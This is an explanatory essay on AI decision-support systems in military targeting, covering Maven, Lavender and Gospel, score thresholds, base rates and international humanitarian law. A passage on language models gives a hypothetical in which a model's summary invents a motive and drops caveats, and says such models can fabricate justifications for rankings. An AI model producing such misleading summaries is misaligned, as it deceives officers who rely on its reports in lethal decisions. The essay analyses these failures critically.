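# Algorithmic recommendations and the displacement of human judgment in military decisions

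## What decision-support systems do in military decisions

A military decision-support system (DSS) is software that analyses data and offers a person detections, rankings or proposed actions, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance, war games and, most contentiously, choosing what and whom to attack. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, as saying that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, while artificial intelligence (AI) cuts hours or days of work to seconds. Few people dispute that an officer still gives the approval, but they disagree about how much of the decision remains the officer's own once software has found, scored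 and listed the target.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the outputs of a decision-support system into descriptions, forecasts and recommendations. A system may flag the minutes of drone video in which a vehicle appears, forecast where enemy troops will move, or nominate a person, object or place for approval as a target.

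Much of what decision-support systems (DSS) do predates the current interest in AI. A traditional DSS follows rules that programmers wrote. For example, an officer enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and the system calculates its range, giving the same answer every time. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and people often find it hard to trace how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the person's role in the decision. They keep the term because it is common, without assuming that it is accurate.

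### The contrast with autonomous weapons

The user of a decision-support system decides about each particular target, while the user of an autonomous weapon system only sets the types of target, the area and the duration in advance. Once activated, the autonomous weapon applies those settings to whatever its sensors detect, and selects and attacks targets without further human action.

An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it. When a decision-support system (DSS) makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes its output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safety measures for DSS have to concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard that output.

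The two categories also overlap. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires without the operator. It is therefore a DSS or an autonomous weapon depending on how its commander has configured it. A DSS can also do more than advise. Once a person approves, the US Army's targeting software sends the target data and the order to fire to the artillery.

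### From transport schedules to target lists

In 1991 US military planners began to use the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which recommended schedules for transporting troops and supplies and checked whether a plan was feasible. It arrived in time for the Gulf War, when the military had to move equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. By 1995 it had saved as much money as the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had spent on AI in thirty years.

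Project Maven brought machine learning closer to the choice of targets. The US Department of Defense set it up in April 2017 to detect objects in drone video, which the military was collecting faster than analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, let its contract lapse after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work. The project's user interface, the Maven Smart System, shows detections, intelligence reports, friendly positions and protected sites on one screen, where operators approve or reject targets and send orders to weapons.

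According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the trial did not go especially well. Two years later the corps had made the system central to its targeting. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 licences covered all US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run operations by region or function.

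Journalists have reported that Israel's Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack, and that its Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Ukraine's Delta merges reports from drones, satellites and soldiers into a shared live map of the battlefield. Outsiders know more about some of these systems than others. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that researchers without privileged access can rarely establish which techniques a system uses or what part it played in a given attack.

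### The targeting process, step by step

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the targeting process into six phases, and NATO uses a very similar scheme. Staff often work on several phases at once and return to earlier ones, but the order is easiest to see with a single candidate target, such as an enemy fuel depot.

**Objectives.** The commander states what the operation should achieve, such as stopping the enemy's armoured units from moving, and sets priorities and criteria for targets. Blanchard and Bruun regard AI support for setting objectives at this level as more an aspiration than a reality, though war games run with AI may influence them indirectly.

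**Target development.** Analysts ask what the armoured units depend on, and work down from the fuel industry as a whole to pipelines, refineries and this one depot. They weigh how much its loss would hurt, how fast the enemy could repair it and what reserves exist elsewhere. If it looks promising, they nominate it and open an electronic folder for the intelligence. Two checks may follow:

- Vetting, in which intelligence agencies examine whether the staff have understood correctly what the place is. It is optional. The commander asks for it where the risk of a mistake is high or civilians may also use the site, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander.
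- Validation, in which a board or similar body confirms that the target serves the objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when troops may use force).

Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other protected places. Finally, the commander approves a list of targets in order of priority. This list often contains more targets than the force can attack in the planning period, so planners draw a "cut line" where aircraft and weapons will probably run out.

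Most reported uses of AI that trouble critics belong to this phase. Detection software marks an object in an image, and identification software assigns it a category, such as "tank" or "fuel storage". A system may also nominate people whose movements and contacts resemble those of known suspects. Ranking software then proposes which cases deserve attention first. All this happens before the board meets and shapes the folder that the board reads.

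**Capabilities analysis.** At this stage, specialists work out which weapon, and how many, would put the depot out of use, which the military calls weaponeering. Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that these estimates hold only for the conditions assumed, and that small changes in the attack can make them wrong. A component of the Maven Smart System recommends which bombers and munitions to assign to a target, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Some commentators hope that AI will improve the estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping the power and water lines around a target.

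**Decision and force assignment.** Planners turn the commander's decision into tasks for particular units. For a planned air attack, this takes about 72 hours from guidance to take-off, because they must match each weapon to an aircraft and each aircraft to a crew, tankers, escorts and radio frequencies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the job to how delivery companies route parcels and think software is ideally suited to it. They found no existing Air Force tool that manages the whole cycle.

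**Execution.** The unit plans its mission and attacks. Decision-support systems can help track the target until the attack. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly used mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target reached a given place.

**Assessment.** Analysts establish what the attack did, with software that can detect damage in images, and their findings feed the next round.

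Unlike a depot, a missile launcher that turns up on a road does not stay where it is, so staff compress the same steps for such targets of opportunity into the current day's operations, and sometimes into much less time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence in these cases, but accept that staff may know the target in less detail before an attack. A recommendation that is already on the screen is presumably most useful in these cases, and staff presumably scrutinize it least.

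International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how armed conflict is fought, applies throughout. Three of its rules matter most for targeting:

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
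- Precautions in attack: they must do what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

The law does not set a numerical threshold for "excessive" or list the steps that count as "feasible", so someone has to judge what those words require in each case. It therefore matters whether the person who approves an attack exercises any judgment.

### Three forms of displacement

A decision-support system displaces human judgment when its output determines a decision that a person formally makes, or fixes the options and criteria the person uses to make it. This can happen in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

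The most familiar way of displacing human judgment is for an officer to confirm a nomination without examining it, assuming that the system or a colleague has checked it. This reflects what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow machine advice more than its reliability warrants. Blanchard and Bruun fear that it could reduce the human being to a "passive approver". Better training or more time per case might help, since the officer could look more closely but doesn't.

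Neither would do much about a system's control over which options an officer sees. If a ranking system chooses forty cases out of several thousand, an officer who examines each one carefully can reject a bad nomination but cannot notice what was left out, whether that is a more important target or a pattern of errors that a wider view would have revealed. Dorsey and Bo (2025) make a similar legal argument in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, based on reported Israeli practice since October 2023. They argue that decision-support systems have moved into the identification, selection and nomination of targets, where they can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter under international humanitarian law. Human staffs filter too. A commander in 2003 also saw only what subordinates passed up, but could call them in and ask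 what they had left out.

The displacement of human judgment is hardest to notice when officers answer a different question from the one the law requires. The principle of distinction requires an attacker to ask whether a person is a combatant. A system supplies a confidence score for how strongly the data about that person match the category "combatant", and people set a threshold above which they will nominate him as a target. If officers then ask only whether the score exceeds the threshold, they may do so conscientiously and still never ask whether he is a combatant. Staff risk the same substitution when they treat an estimate of civilian deaths as if it settled whether those deaths would be excessive. Armies had fallen into this habit before they used AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were already telling planners to concentrate on the effects that the commander wants "rather than simply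 servicing a list of targets".

### The case that software frees people to judge

Defenders of DSS argue that the systems can leave people more time for judgment. Analysts already have more material than they can read, and while they sort video or copy coordinates, they are not considering whether an attack is wise or lawful. Blanchard and Bruun, who are not enthusiasts for DSS, accept that filtering and flagging relieve users of manual review and give them the chance for higher-order thinking. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, lists proponents' larger promises (fewer human errors, better compliance with IHL, less harm to civilians) and finds them hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza.

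Defenders of decision-support systems have good evidence that the work software would replace is prone to error. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both under procedures with many human checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who still build target lists in spreadsheets and slides, which different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. An outdated version can lead to civilian deaths or an attack on one's own side. Keeping one current copy of a list requires no moral judgment, and a commander seems to lose nothing by giving that job to a machine.

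CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. It holds that no system can remove the uncertainty from a question such as what the enemy will do next. A DSS that infers someone's allegiance from his telephone contacts does not deserve the same kind of trust as one that calculates a flight path, even if both display their results in the same way.

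The best-known figure in favour of these systems comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had occupied 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is an impressive saving of labour, but the figure does not show whether the 20 examine each nomination more closely than the 2,000 did, or how many of the 1,980 people no longer needed had been catching mistakes. A commander can use the time saved to think harder about each target or to attack more targets.

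## How a system turns data into a ranked list of targets

The officer who approves a target starts from an entry on a screen. Several processing steps separate that entry from what sensors recorded, and information can be lost at each one. An invented case illustrates these steps. A man of about thirty repairs phones for a living in a city at war, and a decision-support system nominates him as a fighter.

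### From raw data to a profile

The system starts with whatever the armed force has collected about the city, such as phone locations, intercepted calls, chat-group memberships, drone video and population registers. Each item is a record with an identifier, a place and a time. The data doesn't include the repairer's shop sign or his neighbours' opinion of him unless someone has entered them in a form the software can read.

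The records are also less exact than they look on a map. Human Rights Watch (2024), which examined four digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza, notes that cell towers give only a rough position for a phone, and that people in a war zone change numbers and devices. The organisation also found population figures for Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census in data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. The data resembled press descriptions of a tool for monitoring evacuations, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data. CSET warns that uneven sensor coverage and enemy deception can also skew military data.

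Fusion joins the records that seem to concern the same person or object into one profile. The repairer's profile now shows four phone numbers in six months, a home address and two hundred contacts, nine of whom the army already lists as fighters. Joining records can introduce mistakes. Some software uses face recognition to link an image to a name, and the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, notes that poor light, movement and awkward angles make a false match more likely. Images with these problems are common in Gaza.

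When a system fuses data, it can also lose the age and origin of each item. Two reports from a single informant can then look like independent confirmations, and a ten-year-old address can look as current as one from last week. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), the Maven Smart System cross-references open sources with classified military databases, and an outdated record in one of those databases apparently led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Designers can prevent this loss by keeping a date and source beside every field, though this makes the screen more crowded.

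### From a profile to a score

Classification software reduces the profile to a set of numbers, such as how many phones a person has used in six months and what share of his contacts the army already suspects. It compares these with the numbers for known cases and returns a confidence score for the category "fighter". Information that none of the chosen numbers reflects does not affect the score. If an informant reported last year that the repairer had refused to join an armed group, that report may not change his score, even though it is in his file.

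Israel's Lavender is the best-known system of this kind. Human Rights Watch bases its description of Lavender partly on a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technique, positive-unlabelled learning. The developers give the software data on a group of people whom the military already suspects and on a much larger population about whom it has no confirmed information. The software identifies the traits that distinguish the suspects and then searches for them in everyone else.

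A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives some idea of the traits such a system looks for, including social connections, sharing a chat group with a suspect, and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The invented repairer would look suspicious on all of these because he handles customers' phones every day and some of his customers are fighters.

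The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that its information systems are merely tools for analysts. This is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, unless the IDF means that an analyst formally makes the identification. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

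### What a score means

A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the people who receive that score really belong to the category. Many classifiers rank cases sensibly without being calibrated. A score of 0.8 from one of these indicates only that a person resembles the known cases more than someone with a score of 0.7 does.

Positive-unlabelled learning makes calibration especially difficult. Suppose analysts have identified one fighter in five. Software that learns to tell the identified fighters from everyone else estimates the chance that a person is already on the analysts' list, which is lower than the chance that he is a fighter. If the identified fighters were a random sample of all fighters, the correction would be simple:

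probability of being a fighter = score ÷ share of fighters already identified

A raw score of 0.1 would then mean 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 50%. But the army does not know exactly how many fighters there are, so it does not know the share. Intelligence services also do not find fighters at random, since they presumably find more of those who are senior or careless with their phones. Checking the scores afterwards requires independent knowledge of who was a fighter. If the checkers rely on the same phone records that the software used, they will tend to confirm its mistakes.

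Even a well-calibrated score estimates only whether someone fits the category that the labels describe. The labels record whom an intelligence service suspected of belonging to a group. This information is easier to collect than data on the category used in the rule of distinction, and it covers different people. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and fears that the scores would reflect similarly broad definitions if the training data used them. *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, the Israeli publications that revealed Lavender, cited an unnamed source who said the training data had included civil defence workers. Fortune (2024) repeated the claim without verifying it. If it is correct, a rescue worker could receive a high score because the system accurately reproduced its labels. This leaves open whether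 any probability could satisfy the legal test, even with perfect labels.

Scores also become less reliable when conditions change. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and war quickly creates such settings. In peacetime, someone who keeps changing his phone and address may stand out. On 13 October 2023, Israel told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within a day, which gave civilians good reason to do both. A model that still treated such changes as suspicious would have raised the scores of people who were obeying the order. It is not publicly known whether the Israeli military adjusted its model.

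### Thresholds, base rates and the length of the list

Human Rights Watch says reports indicate that officers set Lavender's threshold for nomination. A threshold turns a score into a yes or no, so a man just above it can look the same on a list as a man far above it. The number of wrong names on the list depends on where people set the threshold, and also heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the category sought.

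Suppose that the repairer's city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, so the base rate is 3%. At a given threshold the system flags 90% of the fighters and 2% of everyone else. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person on the list is a fighter:

P(fighter | listed) = P(listed | fighter) × P(fighter) ÷ P(listed)

The top of the fraction is the share of the population who are fighters and on the list, 0.90 × 0.03, or 0.027. The bottom is the share who are on the list, rightly or wrongly, which is 0.027 plus 0.02 × 0.97 for the others, or 0.0464. Dividing gives 0.58, so about 58 per cent of the people listed are fighters. In a population of one million, the system lists 27,000 fighters and 19,400 other people. It lists so many others, despite an error rate of only 2 per cent, because they outnumber the fighters by more than thirty to one.

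Now suppose the commander wants more targets, so the staff lower the threshold until the system identifies 97% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters listed | 27,000 | 29,100 |
| Other people listed | 19,400 | 48,500 |
| Length of the list | 46,400 | 77,600 |
| Fighters as a share of the list | 58% | 37.5% |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 900 |
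| Adults classified correctly | 97.8% | 95.1% |

The lower threshold adds 31,200 names, but only 2,100 of them, about one in fifteen, are fighters. An officer who found that slightly more than half the names on the earlier list were fighters would be badly wrong to assume the same of the new names.

The bottom row shows why accuracy can mislead here. The system classifies almost 98% of adults correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 97% correctly, since 97% of the adults are not fighters. The share of fighters on the list also depends on the base rate, which varies from place to place. In a district where only 1% of adults are fighters, the same error rates would lower that share from 58% to about 31%.

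Additional evidence can fix much of this. Suppose a second source, such as intercepted conversations, also picks out 90% of fighters and 2% of others, and its mistakes are independent of the first source's. Only 24,688 people would appear on both lists, and more than 98% of them would be fighters, though 5,700 other fighters would be missing from at least one list. This is the best argument for combining sources. The argument fails if both sources make the same mistakes, as they would if the second also treated the repairer's customers as his comrades.

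None of these rates comes from a real system, and armed forces do not publish theirs. The closest public equivalent is the 90% that journalists have reported for Lavender. According to *+972*'s unnamed sources, in a passage that iSideWith reproduces, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found it was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The sources also said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt its lists automatically.

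Because the staff sampled from the list, the 90% corresponds to the 58% in the example and doesn't measure how many fighters Lavender missed. It would be a demanding standard. To meet it in the invented city, a system that found 90% of fighters could wrongly flag only about three in every thousand other people. Even then, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people on such a list would have no affiliation with Hamas, and Ynetnews describes a database of tens of thousands. The figure also holds only for the threshold in force when the staff took the sample. IEMed (2025), in an overview of Israel's systems, lists a low threshold for identifying targets among critics' concerns.

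### From the list to the screen

Nobody can study tens of thousands of names, so software ranks them using each nomination's score and some measure of its military importance. If the software multiplies the two numbers, a suspected commander with a score of 0.6 and an importance of 10 gets 6, ahead of an artillery position with a score of 0.95 and an importance of 5, which gets 4.75. The more doubtful target ranks higher, and an officer who sees only the order cannot tell why. The Decoder relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system also recommends weapons for the targets, taking into account how many are in stock and how they have performed before.

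The display is the last step before a person decides. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN) describes a March 2026 video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how Maven moves a detection into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously moved detections by hand across what Stanley called "about eight or nine systems". Reducing these transfers reduces copying errors, but it also gives staff fewer chances to notice that a target looks wrong.

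A good display lets the officer trace an entry back to the evidence, but the officer also has to do so. *+972* reported that Israeli officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind Lavender's choices (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Being able to trace an entry also makes it easier to learn from mistakes. After an erroneous US strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, according to War on the Rocks. Investigators cannot do the same for a nomination if no one can follow how the software arrived at it.

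### What language models add

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. When it is connected to targeting software, staff can ask questions in ordinary English and have it summarize a long file in a page or rank forty cases by priority. This is useful in a busy headquarters, which has many such tasks.

Suppose that the repairer's file contains a score of 0.71 against a threshold of 0.70, an undated address, one report from an untested informant and the old report that he refused to join. A language model might condense this into two sentences: the subject is a communications technician with links to nine known fighters, and he changes phones frequently to avoid surveillance. The first sentence is roughly true, but the second adds a motive that appears nowhere in the file. The summary also omits the narrow margin, the undated address and the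 refusal. An officer who saw the score of 0.71 might have asked how far to trust it, but the summary reads as if a colleague who knows the case had written it.

CSET cautions that language models can present incorrect information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Fabricated justifications matter most when officers try to check a ranking. If an officer asks the model why it put a case at the top of the list, it will generate a plausible reason that may not describe how it produced the ranking. Rewording the request may also change the ranking. Human analysts also leave out caveats, but over the years an officer learns whose summaries to treat with care.

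Staff could also use these abilities to question a nomination, by instructing a model to list every item that counts against it and the date of each. *War on the Rocks* proposes AI that continuously tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The person reading the results would still need the underlying file, because a model can miss a real objection or invent one, just as it can invent a motive.

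### Claude inside the Maven Smart System

The best-known example of a language model inside targeting software is Claude, from the American company Anthropic. Named officials have confirmed that it was there. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". What Claude did inside Maven is less certain, because most of the detailed accounts rely on unnamed sources.

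*US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays the strongest claim, which comes from the Washington Post. Two unnamed sources said that Maven, with Claude built in, generated hundreds of possible targets before the attack on Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of the Post's reporting, adds that the Pentagon began integrating Claude in late 2024 to propose targets, help with logistics and summarize intelligence reports. Unnamed sources also told Lyngaas that tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders.

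Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude. It cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* for the view that Claude does not itself recommend targets but helps to synchronise Maven's other components. It also notes that Maven could fuse data and assess bomb damage before it had a language model. Scientific American likewise describes Claude's role as summarising information.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. "Maven with Claude generated hundreds of targets" can be true even if older software made every detection and Claude only collected and arranged the results. Even that smaller role matters. A BBC report from October 2026, republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites a source who had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven and who said officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went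 up the chain of command. If a senior officer reads only the brief, whatever selects its contents determines what he knows about the target. Other unnamed sources told the BBC that analysts fed Maven's imagery data into Claude and other language models to identify potential targets, which goes beyond summarising.

Sources also disagree about when Claude left Maven. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic because the company refused to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, the Pentagon set a six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's products. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, reports that a Marine Corps colonel, Arlon Smith, said on the record in March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. The BBC's sources, however, said that the department was still using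 Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. Michael had said that the whole department's transition was about 90% complete, so some of this late use may have been outside Maven, but his account is hard to reconcile with theirs. In October the Pentagon stated that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", a statement also quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

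Other language models have replaced Claude. According to Michael, Maven's users like the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find xAI's Grok "way faster" than either. Neither comment is about how often the new models get a file wrong. Scientific American notes that each model fails in its own ways, so what staff learned about Claude's mistakes may not help them catch those of its successors.

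## When a probability score becomes the test for an attack

The invented phone repairer has a score of 0.71, and the threshold is 0.70. An officer opens the repairer's file and has to decide whether the man is a lawful target. The score on the screen lets the officer answer an easier question, whether 0.71 is more than 0.70, and he can answer it correctly without learning anything about the man.

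### What the law requires in cases of doubt

The main written rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object. If they still doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for houses, schools, places of worship and other places normally used for civilian purposes. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but both accept some of its rules as customary law.

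The duty to verify comes first. An officer who could settle a doubt by asking an informant, or by watching a house for another day, must do so if feasible. The presumption of civilian status then applies if doubt remains.

The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough. If any doubt counted, an army could hardly ever attack a fighter out of uniform, because intelligence is rarely certain. Britain's military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". The US position used to be even more permissive. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, recounts that the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* quoted the rules on doubt and then denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Another post on the blog quotes the Pentagon's concern that a presumption would increase the risk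 to civilians, presumably because it would reward fighters for posing as civilians.

In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed this. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual describes this presumption as the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgment. When it announced the change, the Pentagon also said that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

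American lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) called the new reading of the law significant but thought it created confusion about implementation. Michael Meier argued that the presumption already reflected US practice, but a later post on Articles of War questioned this. The new wording gives an officer a starting point but doesn't specify how strongly the information must indicate that someone is a target, so it doesn't settle whether a score of 0.71 is enough.

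### How the threshold takes over

A threshold can enter the targeting process for a harmless reason. Suppose an intelligence unit has a million profiles and a few hundred analysts, so it opens a file on anyone who scores above 0.70. A wrong score wastes an hour of an analyst's time. Then a war begins, commanders ask for more targets, and analysts spend less time on each file. Eventually they check almost nothing, and the unit uses the threshold to choose whom to attack instead of whom to investigate. A wrong score now leads to someone's death, even though the software and the scores may be the same as before.

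The laws of war presume that people are civilians, and Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population creates the opposite presumption, that they are military objectives. In practice, the repairer starts as a suspect, and someone has to find a reason to take him off the list. His score is also based only on information the army has already collected, while Article 57 requires officers to find out whatever else they feasibly can.

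People set the threshold, as the head of AI at Unit 8200 acknowledged in his 2023 presentation: "We rank the results and determine the threshold." People also choose whom to label as fighters in the training data. The officer who approves a target controls neither choice and may not know when either has changed.

### What *+972* reported about Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, made this problem famous. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with *Local Call*, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

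By their account, the army in earlier wars bombed a person's home only if he was a senior militant. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the man's role, find his address and establish when he was there. Staff could do this for only a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders extended home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. According to a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

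Officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as potential targets. After a sample check found it 90% accurate, the army told officers to treat its selections much like orders.

One human check on the target's identity remained. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly checking that the person was a man, which he could usually tell from the voice. The reasoning was that Hamas's military wing has no women, so a female voice meant the software had made a mistake. This check would catch a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said such handovers caused most of the mistakes. Other officers said the people wrongly identified included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and men who shared a fighter's name and nickname.

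The most troubling claim comes from B., who said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more. If this is true, a man could become a target overnight because the army had run out of people with higher ratings, although it had learned nothing new about him. A threshold that moves for this reason cannot reflect how much doubt the law allows about a man, because that does not depend on how many others are left to attack.

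Relatively junior officers had similar discretion. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes, on his own initiative. He later considered this a serious decision, and said that senior commanders did not make such decisions.

"Mistakes were treated statistically," another officer said. An officer who was unsure whether Lavender was right about a particular man could still go ahead because the results were acceptable overall. One of his colleagues defended this because he thought that in wartime only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time, and that the army had to accept a margin of error for the rest.

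The officers' accounts do not fully agree, so it is unclear how long the loosest rules applied. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. But the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another officer said the army extended the tracking to everyone on them a few weeks after that.

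The Lieber Institute infers from the 37,000 people listed and the 10% error rate that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians, although neither number shows how many people the army attacked. The inference is plausible, and multiplying the two numbers gives 3,700 people wrongly on the list. But the 10% comes from a sample taken at one time, and the 37,000 is a peak that depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Lowering a threshold usually raises the share of wrong names, as the calculation for the invented city showed, so 3,700 could be too low. *+972* also describes the 90% in one passage as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. The difference could be large, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed many civilians.

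### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF rejects this account. In a June 2024 statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. Under its procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. Staff may not rely solely on a person's inclusion in the database. The IDF adds that such tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

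If officers followed these procedures, the score never became the test for an attack. But most of the statement is about what the regulations require, while *+972*'s sources described what officers did in the first weeks of the war, so both could be accurate. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, reconciles them this way in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) and points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He suggests that the tools were built to help analysts and that officers began to use them to validate targets after the shock of 7 October.

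In a sharp reply below Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected to treating unnamed sources as reliable without knowing their biases or how much they had seen. Cox thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the IDF cared about the law and was using technology to improve its targeting. The warning about sources is fair, but Cox did not claim any inside knowledge of Lavender, and later reporting has supported parts of the original story.

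### The rules that commanders set

The fullest later account is *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of them confirmed that Lavender scores each person on how likely he is to be a militant. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's description of Lavender as a database that only organizes information.

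The *Post* also reported a rule that *+972* had not. Before the war, officers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Two people said the army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no confirmation, and another person said that at times staff only had to confirm that the target was male. One of the *Post*'s sources thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said the problem was that "then they sometimes cut all the work."

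The evidence suggests that practice varied between units and over time, and that some reviews were very short. The *Post* reported that vetting could take from three minutes to five hours, but this range covered recommendations from both Lavender and Gospel, the system that nominates buildings. The same article described checks that covered only whether the target was male, much as *+972* had. Some readers have still taken the *Post*'s investigation as a correction of *+972*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) goes further than the article when it cites it in a footnote for the view that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The footnote also cites the article for the view that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

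The second point is well supported, and *+972*'s sources would hardly dispute it. Commanders decided that junior militants were worth bombing at home, and they set the minimum score and the number of confirming sources officers needed. In a follow-up article by +972 Magazine, experts in law and AI warfare likewise attributed the killing to human decisions. But this does not show that people were judging each case. Commanders made a few general decisions that settled thousands of individual ones, and the officer who saw a particular man's file had little left to decide. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His judgment was displaced because his superiors had chosen to use the score as the test for an attack. A more accurate model would not have restored it, but requiring two human sources again might have.

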